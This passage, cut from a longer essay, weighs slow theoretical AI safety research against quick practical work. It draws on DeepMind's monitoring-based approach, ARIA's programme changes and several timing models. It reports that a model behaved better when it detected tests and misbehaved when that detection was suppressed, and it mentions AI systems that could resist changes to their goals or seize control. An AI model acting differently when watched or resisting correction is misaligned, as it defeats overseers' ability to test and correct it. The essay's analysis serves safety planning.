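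For the six-year programme, 3.5% is probably too pessimistic. The researcher can choose a question that looks ready to be answered and change it if she gets stuck, and a partial answer might still be useful. A conjecture, by contrast, is fixed, and only a proof or a counterexample will resolve it. But a conjecture is also a problem that has already been stated precisely. Many questions in agent foundations have not been, and the record of mathematics suggests that most of the wait may come after that step.

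AI may also make the historical half-life obsolete. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. If AI often solves such problems, theorists with well-posed problems could finish much sooner than their predecessors. But the same progress would probably also bring transformative AI sooner, and it would help researchers less if they still have to formulate their problems.

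### How Google DeepMind plans for an unknown date

Some organisations have already had to decide what to do about slow research, and a few have published their reasons. These statements are good evidence of how informed people reacted to rapid AI progress, but poor evidence of whether they were right, because transformative AI has not arrived and nobody will learn what the abandoned work would have produced. The statements also make changes of course look more common than they are, because a team that carries on usually has nothing to announce.

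Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They considered approaches that might offer more general theoretical guarantees but were unsure these would be ready in time. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive and think it could plausibly exist by 2030.

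They therefore want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that the company could put its safety measures in place quickly whenever it needed them. This favours measures that fit easily into the way companies already build and run AI. For example, a company can monitor what a model does and restrict what it can access, as it would with an employee it did not trust. Such measures will have flaws, but a company can use an early version now and improve it for as long as time allows.

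An anytime measure has such a short payoff lag that S is close to 100% on almost any forecast, as with the monitoring tool in the six-year example.

Ord and DeepMind are similarly uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive, but Ord thinks people in AI safety probably do too little slow work, while DeepMind concentrates on measures that could be ready at short notice. Their different roles explain much of this disagreement. Ord is advising individuals in a field that he believes already prepares heavily for early arrival. DeepMind might build the system itself, and if it does so in 2030, it will need some safety measures by then, because even an excellent theory finished in 2040 would come too late.

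Shah and colleagues use anytime measures and postpone work on new risks from superintelligence and on *goal drift*, in which a system's goals change over time. They assume that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly when companies increase computing power and research effort gradually, which lets them prepare for the next few steps in capability and adjust as they go.

Agent foundations is supposed to help with these postponed problems. Yet Shah and colleagues also think AI could speed up its own development so much that people would have very little time to react to new problems. Postponing the theory is reasonable if somebody else is working on it or if AI can do it quickly later, but otherwise it is a serious gamble.

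### Interpretability researchers choose nearer goals

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, explaining everything a model does in terms of the computations inside it. Nanda had given up that hope by the time Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. The team announced its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda explained it to other researchers in a talk dated 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

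The team now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safety of advanced AI and tests its progress on current models. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially within two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon and that the cases where it does are the most important to influence.

Timelines were only part of the reason. The team believes research with quick feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, and says this would matter even if AGI were twenty years away. Models had also started to behave in ways worth studying, such as recognising when they were being tested, and the team had been disappointed with the ambitious work, including its own.

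Much of the disappointment concerned *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them. Researchers got the components to reconstruct the original activity more accurately, which is the standard measure, but could not tell what a better score meant for understanding the model.

The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The components were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, so the team reduced this work without dismissing it.

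A result from Anthropic influenced the team's thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at detecting tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with detecting a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Lindsey's team derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and this simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on.

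The DeepMind team now gives an open-ended project about two weeks to show promise. The researchers then look for an objective test of what they think they have found, and they recommend extending the time only once. Altair's agenda could not pass such a test, since he expected no notable results in the first year or two. A rule like this keeps researchers from wasting years, but it would also end any programme whose early work cannot be tested.

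The DeepMind team acknowledges one of Lindsey's projects as an exception. It involved a month or two of exploring what a model's "assistant" character consists of, without a clear goal, and eventually revealed a pattern that might make models harder to manipulate. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. The team attributes his success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

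A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay compares quick experiments on a model to finding a software bug by printing messages, which gives a few confusing clues at a time. It compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from present models, so someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing whether it will still work then.

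The essay disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than 1,500 channels, which formed a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour. OpenAI's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress, although the comparison is imperfect because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing one. Every technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have plenty of room to measure progress but also a very long way to go.

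Readers disagreed about whether the goal is achievable. One argued that a person could never hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that aiming for a less complete understanding would hardly differ from the pragmatic approach. That reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because their results seem more likely to apply to very different systems. Another reader thought a project should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

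By that standard, slow progress in 2024 is weak evidence against the ambitious goal and stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders, which had failed specific tests. The DeepMind team similarly says that full reverse-engineering might work with more time and should remain one bet among several. Its advice is about where one more researcher would do the most good.

### ARIA changes its Safeguarded AI programme

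The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields such as energy. ARIA hoped this would persuade countries to allow powerful AI to operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions.

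One part of the programme was to build mathematical tools, another to train AI systems to use them, and a third to apply the results. ARIA set aside £18 million for the training. ARIA (2025) invited proposals by 1 October for work running from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA then stopped the selection before choosing a team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), programme director David Dalrymple says that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would probably soon produce many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. When he told a colleague that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, the colleague asked why they didn't stop at once.

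The training project's value fell because someone else was likely to produce the same result, which is a different risk from finishing too late. The project would have lasted only two years, and on most forecasts it had a good chance of finishing before transformative AI. In the formula, *S* could stay high while *M* dropped towards zero. Theory with no commercial use is less exposed to this risk because companies have less reason to produce it.

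ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although projects already under way could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency had assumed developers might keep high-risk AI from open release, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. In the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Ord warns that conditions may change before slow work is finished, and two of this programme's assumptions failed in about two years.

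But ARIA kept funding theory. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which she describes as "long-horizon technical bets". Part of this work is to find a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as software and power grids. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which programmers later built much of the modern database industry.

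Meanwhile, the applied work became faster. ARIA now funds teams that work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, while another team tries to break the software. Dalrymple prefers this kind of application partly because information technology gives quicker feedback and could have an impact sooner. The work is now a mixture of quick projects and slow foundational research, with less in between.

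ARIA and DeepMind both chose nearer goals for some of their work, but their decisions are not fully independent evidence that this was wise. Dalrymple relied partly on METR's measurements, which many others in the field also use. Nanda contributed to DeepMind's anytime approach as well as leading the interpretability team. People could also interpret the same progress differently. Within weeks of these announcements, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later.

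ARIA's programme ends in December 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses of its tools to come after that, from people outside the programme. According to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist by then. ARIA has prepared for something like this by designing the tools so that AI systems can use and extend them while people check the systems' work.

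## Mathematical models of when to do which research

ARIA could have kept its £18 million until people knew more about the AI systems they would have to make safe. A funder cannot use the break-even ratio to decide whether to wait, because it compares two projects that start on the same day and leaves out everyone else's work. Since 2014, several researchers have tried to model how the value of safety work depends on when people do it.

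### Work to do early and work to leave for later

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) gives one reason to postpone work and four reasons to start soon.

The reason to postpone is *nearsightedness*, which means that the further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have been a better use of her time, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway.

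The reasons to start soon apply to particular kinds of work:

- *Course setting* means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction. A correction is worth more if it comes before people have spent years going the wrong way.
- *Self-improvement* includes education and better-run organisations, which are useful for longer if they come early.
- *Growth* is work that increases how much work other people do later, for example by recruiting them. One early hour of it could produce a hundred later hours.
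- *Serial depth* is the number of steps in a piece of serial work. The more steps there are, the earlier the work has to start.

Ord guessed that direct research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more growth and course setting over the following decade, and more direct research in the decades after that. He made exceptions for some early direct research, mainly because it could show whether a danger was real, win academic respect or keep supporters interested.

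Of the considerations, only serial depth favours slow theory, and he was least sure about it. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most, whereas Soares's invented example needs 25 years. A lot depends on which figure is closer for agent foundations, and neither comes from measuring theoretical research.

Ord also assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. He therefore expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If recruitment makes a field grow by 20% a year, an hour of recruiting turns into about 95 hours over 25 years, but only about 2.5 hours over five. Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem as the danger gets closer. Someone who expects transformative AI in five years therefore has much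 less reason to recruit others instead of doing research herself. But her research would have to be quick, because slow research, like recruitment, needs time.

The Global Priorities Project also published the essay. In 2026 a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum drew attention to it again and asked whether the field had divided its effort well since its publication. One reader replied that the field still lacked enough talented and powerful people, and that it had several times drawn resources away from successful growth work. Another thought that people who expect AI soon dominate the discussion more than the probability of early arrival justifies. These are individual impressions, but the second concerns a quantity that is important in the next model.

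### Logarithmic returns

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) puts some of these considerations into formulas. Cotton-Barratt compared a scenario in which AI comes soon, within 20 years, with one in which it comes later, between 20 and 70 years away. Nearly everyone at the time thought the later scenario much more likely. He asked whether an extra unit of work might still do more good if it prepared for the early one.

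His argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose all anyone knows about a problem is that solving it takes between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and that the answer is equally likely to be in the tens, the hundreds or the thousands. The chance that *x* researcher-years are enough is then

P(x) = log₁₀(x/10) / 3.

A hundred researcher-years give a one in three chance of success, and a thousand give two in three. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. After x researcher-years, one more raises the chance by about 0.145/x, which is 0.145 percentage points at 100 researcher-years and a tenth of that at 1,000.

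The total includes all the work anyone will do before the solution is needed. If AI comes soon, only the people working today can help. If it comes later, many more people will have had time to work on the problem, so one person's contribution makes less difference.

For each scenario, let *p* be its probability and *r* the total effort that people will have put into it by the time AI arrives. Let *n* be the relevance of today's work, which is lower when nearsightedness causes more mistakes. The value of an extra unit of work is p × n/r. Dividing the value for the early scenario by the value for the later one gives

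(p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and there were five estimates of each of the others. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for effort, so the result is

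0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Extra work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Without the probability, the ratio is 1.5 × 10 = 15, which corresponds to what MacAskill and Taylor call leverage in their more recent estimates.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work. Suppose people have already put *h* units of work into a problem, and the total will grow by a factor *g* before AI arrives. One more unit today raises the final total from gh to g(h + 1). That is an increase of 1/h in proportional terms, whatever *g* is. With logarithmic returns, the value of the extra unit is therefore p/h, and the date of AI's arrival matters only through the probability. The comparison becomes

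(p_soon/p_later) × (h_later/h_soon) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Here 3 is the median estimate of how much more work people had already done on the later problem. In this model, work for the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two results.

### How much the inputs change the answer

| | Lowest estimates | Medians | Highest estimates |
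|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort, later ÷ soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past effort, later ÷ soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Result if work does not attract more work** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Result if it does** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The extremes are unlikely to match anyone's real views, because they combine the lowest or highest answers from different people. Changing one input at a time is more informative. In the first model, the early scenario stays ahead with the lowest estimate of probability or of relevance, but falls behind if the later problem will receive less than about three times as much total effort, as one of the five people estimated. In the second model, the early scenario comes out ahead if the ratio of past effort is above 4.5, as it is in two of the five estimates.

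The first model's answer therefore depends heavily on how much work each scenario will get, and this has probably changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for early AI partly because they would look silly if it didn't arrive. Ord now believes that the field prepares heavily for early arrival. If both scenarios will get equal effort and nothing else has changed, the first model gives 0.33, which favours later scenarios three to one. But on Kokotajlo's forecasts, AI is now more likely to arrive before 2035 than after. The 3.3 is therefore not an estimate for 2026.

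The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt warns that other rates of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. For example, if success rises with the square root of effort, the effort ratio of 10 becomes about 3.2, and the first model's result falls to 1.04. The two scenarios then deserve almost equal attention. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when a problem's difficulty is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, but less reasonable for a proof that is useless until it is complete.

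In 2015, "soon" meant any time up to 2035, so a six-year theory programme that finishes in January 2033 would be ready in time for part of the early scenario. Cotton-Barratt's example of work suited to that scenario was the theoretical problem of *value loading*, or how to give an AI system the right goals. His example for the later scenario was encouraging more people to take up careers in AI safety, which might take decades to produce benefits. The model therefore supports direct research over recruitment, and it has no term for how long a piece of research takes.

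The model does help the case for slow research, because with the median inputs neither scenario beats the other by more than a factor of about three. Cotton-Barratt concludes that an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. Someone with a rare talent for theory could reasonably ignore a threefold disadvantage.

### How fast a funder should spend

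Funders can also invest their money and spend it later. In 2022, two researchers modelled this choice by treating everyone who funds work on AI risk as a single funder with about $4 billion. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence. If *R* is the stock of research and *x* is the yearly spending on it, the stock changes at the rate

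x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R.

The exponent 0.3 gives diminishing returns, so doubling the spending produces research only 1.23 times as fast. The exponent *α* is positive if existing research makes further research cheaper, for example by splitting a problem into parts that separate teams can tackle, and negative if the field gets stuck on a few hard questions. The last term reduces the value of research by 3% each year as it becomes less relevant. Influence fades much faster, halving in under three years.

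The two stocks together determine how well prepared people are. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so additional preparedness helps a lot in the middle of the curve and little at either end. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, by contrast, the first units of work are always the most valuable.

Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so the model adds up the results over every possible date. Let *Q(t)* be the probability of success if AI arrives at time *t*, and *p(t)* the probability density of arrival then. The funder tries to maximise

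∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt.

The final factor reduces the value of later success by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might happen first or make the work useless.

The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The problem counts as easy if the chance of success would have been 25% had AI arrived immediately, medium if 10%, and hard if 4%. Two entries are ranges because the researchers gave slightly different figures in different places.

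| Median arrival of AI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Actual spending was at most about 3% a year, so funders were spending too slowly in every case. In most cases, though, the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending the investment returns and keeping the original sum.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if AI is likely to come later. This is probably because a hard problem starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, where a little more preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder with decades available can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part. Waiting gains little when only eight years are available, and money left over when AI arrives has no value in the model.

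The researchers also varied *α* to see what happens when research is highly serial. As they expected, faster spending was best when research divides easily among many people. To their surprise, the best spending rate was also faster for highly serial research than for research in between, and they left the explanation for later work. This result is only weak evidence for slow theory, because it is unexplained and comes from one setting of a model with about 40 adjustable inputs.

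The model is more informative about betting on long timelines, which means saving for late arrival while believing that AI will probably come soon. This was only occasionally the best plan. The researchers describe one such case, which combines these conditions:

- Success is very unlikely at present, but becomes much more likely once preparation reaches a level that is achievable within a few decades.
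- The yearly discount for other catastrophes is low.
- Influence over AI developers either matters little or will not become much more expensive.

In the researchers' example, the median arrival date is 2030 and the chance of success is only 0.1% if AI arrives immediately. Someone who believes that only a complete theory of agency can make AI safe might accept numbers like these. She would have a coherent reason to focus her work on futures in which AI arrives late, because she thinks nothing can be done in the others. Most people in AI safety are less pessimistic about early arrival, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

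A reviewer objected that the model should have been a game between funders. A single organisation that controlled all the money could choose the best schedule, but each funder controls only a part and has to consider how the others will respond. For example, a patient funder who sees others spending heavily now may do more good by saving, so that some money is left if AI comes late. An impatient funder who notices this may spend even faster. The reviewer had modelled the problem as a simple game and reached different conclusions.

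The researchers replied that funders of AI safety share a goal, so they are similar enough to a single funder. This is plausible for two foundations that talk every week, but less so when much of the safety research is done by AI companies, which also want to sell products. The reviewer also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One affected the value of last-minute spending after a clear warning that AI is close, although the main results assume no such warning. The general finding that funders have less reason to hold on to money the sooner AI is likely to arrive is easier to trust than the percentages.

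### Safety research during takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks a similar question about an AI company's computing power. The paper, from November 2026, covers only takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts. In Gan's model, the company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Gan mainly asks where extra computing power for safety research should come from, but the model also shows when that research does the most good.

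Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *K*, which reduces all later danger. If the danger in a given month would be *d* without this knowledge, it is

d × e^(−K).

Adding 0.69 to *K* halves the danger in every later month. The danger comes partly from each month people live with a powerful model and partly from each step to a stronger one, and the added knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. A method therefore protects people for the whole of takeoff if it is discovered in the first month, but only for a few weeks if it is discovered in the last.

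The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgements and from Gan's own assumptions:

- At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.
- A 12-month pause at the start would lower that chance to 40%. This judgement determines how productive safety research is in the model.
- Computing power doubles every six months. The company starts with 50% of it in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.
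- Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, and none remains after takeoff.

Gan then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. With that allowance, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing power to safety research lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to 57.7%. Devoting more at the start and less later lowers it to 51.0% for the same loss of services. A simple version of this schedule, with 25.8% for safety at first and 5% afterwards, lowers it to 52.1%. If the chance of losing control starts at 25% instead of 75%, a constant share lowers it to 16.3%, and putting more into safety early lowers it to 13.8%.

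Early research is better partly because it reduces more of the danger still to come, and partly because customers lose less when the company has less computing power and weaker models. "Early" covers more than the first few weeks, though. In the simple version, the company makes its switch when capability has covered 30% of the distance, which on Gan's full-speed path happens about 12 months into the 18.

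Waiting would be better if safety research became productive fast enough during takeoff. Gan calculates that if its productivity rises steadily with capability, it would have to rise more than about 3.2 times, and even that might not be enough. The paper tests a threefold rise and finds that it does not change the order.

But the basic scenario assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of takeoff, while the productivity of safety research stays the same. The case for acting early is therefore not settled for someone who expects AI systems to be as good at safety research as at capability research.

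The scenario also assumes that safety research works well. With a quarter of the assumed productivity and the same underlying dangers, the chance of losing control at full speed is 97.9%, and a constant extra share for safety lowers it only to 96.8%. When research achieves so little, its timing hardly matters. Gan says the numbers follow from one set of judgements and are not estimates of the real danger. The model also includes only one company and represents its rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay.

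The same assumptions can show what happens to a slow theory that arrives during takeoff. Suppose a theory programme eventually produces a method that halves all the danger remaining on Gan's full-speed path. Its effect depends on when it is ready:

| When the method is ready | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 50% |
| 12 months into takeoff | 54% |
| 15 months into takeoff | 58% |
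| After takeoff | 75% |

The method is still very valuable after 15 months because most of the danger comes near the end of takeoff. If takeoff started in January 2032, the programme that finishes in January 2033 would be 12 months late but would still achieve more than four fifths of what it could have achieved at the start of takeoff. Under the formula M × S, it would be worth nothing if the milestone were the Automated Coder. If takeoff started in January 2031, takeoff would be over by July 2032 and the method would come too late.

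This illustration favors the theory because it assumes that the company can apply a new method on the day researchers finish it, even to AI systems it has already built. Lifland and colleagues fear that AI with bad goals could already be building its successors by then. If such systems could resist a change to their goals, or if the company needed a year to adopt the method, the 12-month and 15-month rows would look much more like the last row.

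### The missing minimum time

The most serious omission from these models, for slow research, is a minimum time to finish. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, every unit of work adds a little to the chance of success, whether AI arrives in three years or thirty. In the spending model, more money always speeds up research, although producing it ten times as fast costs about 2,150 times as much. Soares's example, by contrast, involves serial work that no amount of money can shorten.

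Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closest to including a minimum time for safety research. It examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. The most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the company's computing power, so the research takes at least about 17 months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

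In Gan's model, the speed of safety research depends on its share of computing power. That share cannot exceed 100%, so more chips would not shorten the minimum time the research takes, but more productive research methods would. The minimum time for agent foundations depends instead on how long people need to have one idea after another. In both cases, research below a certain speed cannot be ready in time, and spending more on it does not help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that many practical preparations may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders forecast.

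The models also combine all safety research into one stock. A year of work on a monitoring tool and a year of work on a theory of agency add to the same total, so the models cannot show which to choose. A funder can use the spending model to conclude that spending 30% a year is right if the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2030, but not to decide whether to fund six-week or six-year projects.

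A minimum time is easy to add to the six-year example. Suppose the monitoring tool is worth 1 if the milestone comes after January 2033 and *k* if it comes before, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. The expected value of the tool is k × (1 − S) + S, and that of the theory is still M × S. They are equal when

M = 1 + k × (1 − S)/S.

If *k* is 1, this is the original break-even ratio, 1/S. If returns are logarithmic and today's work is equally relevant to both cases, *k* is total effort in the later case divided by total effort in the earlier one.

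| Forecast | S | M needed if k = 1 | M needed if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | 71% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Even odds | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 37% | 2.7 | 6.1 |

Diminishing returns therefore make the theory programme harder to justify, especially for people who expect AI soon. A researcher who thinks her theory would be three times as valuable as the tool could choose the theory on any of these forecasts if *k* is 1. If *k* is 3, she should choose it only if she agrees with Ord.

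## Estimates of how much more work counts if AI comes soon

The ratio *k* in the last calculation is a form of leverage, and a researcher needs an estimate of it as well as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. For example, if she gives early arrival only a 30% chance, but her work would reduce the risk of catastrophe three times as much in that case, she should still prepare for it, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1.

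In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how large this difference is in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines*. His own timelines had been getting shorter, and he and his colleagues were very unsure what this should mean for their plans. The answers pointed in both directions. If AI came soon, people in AI safety would know which companies were going to build it, and some of them already worked there. If it came late, they would have more money and knowledge. In 2026 several people put numbers on such considerations, or at least took a side.

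### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

In a March 2026 comment on Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be broad but argued that most of the field's talent should still focus on short timelines. One reason is that he saw a 50% chance of full automation of AI R&D within five years. His other reasons concern leverage, so they would have some force even for someone who shared Ord's forecast.

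One reason each person's work would count for more if AI comes soon is that few others would have time to help. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 formula is based on this neglect. Delaney adds that few people take a near-term explosion in AI capabilities very seriously, which gives those who do outsized influence.

It is less clear whether short timelines are still neglected inside AI safety. Ord thinks the field already prepares heavily for early arrival. A reader of his essay disagreed, having seen almost no reports on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. They could both be right about different parts of the field. But leverage depends on total effort, including by governments and companies, and that total will almost certainly be smaller if AI comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2040.

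One answer to Kokotajlo's question gives a reason to doubt this comparison for very long timelines. If AI takes a very long time to arrive, the likely cause is an "AI winter", in which people lose interest in AI and treat those who warned about it as discredited. Safety work could then be as neglected as it is now, or more so.

Greenblatt also thinks it is easier to plan useful work if AI comes soon, because less will have changed by then. A researcher who prepares for 2028 can study models that resemble the dangerous ones and talk to the companies that will build them. He expects psychological benefits too, since people tend to think more practically about events that are close. This last claim seems plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and the effect probably varies from person to person.

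He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous and that most work achieves more where the danger is greater. Delaney explains how this can matter even to an optimist. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI comes early, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance that it comes late, with a 5% risk. The early case contributes 10 percentage points of risk and the late case 3.75, so the early case accounts for nearly three quarters of the total risk despite being less likely.

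Greenblatt also expects work for short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, while work for long timelines tends to help less if AI comes early. In the six-year example, the monitoring tool would still be a starting point for better tools in 2035, but a half-finished theory might be no use to anyone in 2030. Delaney similarly argues that people who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if AI comes late, but people who prepare for late arrival may not be able to if it comes early.

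This argument applies less well to theory that has to be developed one step after another. If the researcher spends three years on monitoring before turning to theory, she finishes in 2036 instead of 2033, and what she learns in those three years may not shorten the six years of theory work. MacAskill and Taylor also warn that putting off all long-timeline work has drawbacks.

Preparing for AI to arrive early can also do harm. Someone who believes AI is coming soon anyway can use that belief to justify building it first, hoping to be more careful than competitors, and may make it arrive sooner. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines usually has little downside if AI comes late. This is easy to accept for a monitoring tool but much more doubtful for founding another AI company.

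The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously comes from people who think a large share of the work should aim to make the future as good as possible, not just prevent disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He does not currently accept either claim, but describes himself as very uncertain.

### The value of the future that people save

MacAskill and Taylor had developed this objection two months earlier in their note for Forethought, as an answer to the general argument for short timelines. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI R&D:

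- *By the end of 2027.* One of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Takeoff is fast because it comes mainly from better software. Governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreements on transformative AI exist.
- *By the end of 2035.* The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of doing so. AI at today's level or above has spread through the economy for about a decade, and takeoff is probably slower.
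- *By the end of 2045.* China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, and the AI safety community has had twenty more years to learn and to gather resources.

Most arguments about leverage ask in which of these scenarios people can reduce the risk of an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humans, by the largest amount. MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding a takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where a takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. If some action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, a footnote to the Forethought note gives its value as

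(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the value of making a takeover less likely, and the second is the value of making the future better if no takeover happens. For example, an action that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point, and does nothing else, is worth 0.01 × K₀, so the same reduction in risk is worth more in a scenario with a better future.

The two authors separately estimated K₀ by guessing four probabilities for each scenario and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on people having avoided a takeover and the problems in the rows above it.

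| Probability that people | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| avoid extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| avoid other catastrophes, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| give power to those with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| reflect well on their values and strike good bargains | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
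| **Value of the future (K₀)** | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

The last row multiplies the probabilities above it. Taylor's published value for 2045 is 0.14, which seems to be a slip.

Taylor and MacAskill both think the future would be worth most if automation comes in 2035. In 2027, a fast takeoff could let a handful of people seize power before anyone else reacted. By 2045, an authoritarian government is more likely to lead, and both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. Taylor estimates that the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 1.54 times. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore prepare for 2027 only if she could cut it by more than about 1.3 to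 1.5 points there.

The two authors disagree about the value itself by a factor of roughly four to five, depending on the scenario, mostly because MacAskill thinks few people have good enough values. This disagreement nearly cancels out when they compare one date with another. But the advantage of 2035 comes mainly from the third and fourth rows of the table, which are the hardest guesses to check. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and the note records particular doubt about the last of the four.

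MacAskill and Taylor then give different advice for different kinds of work:

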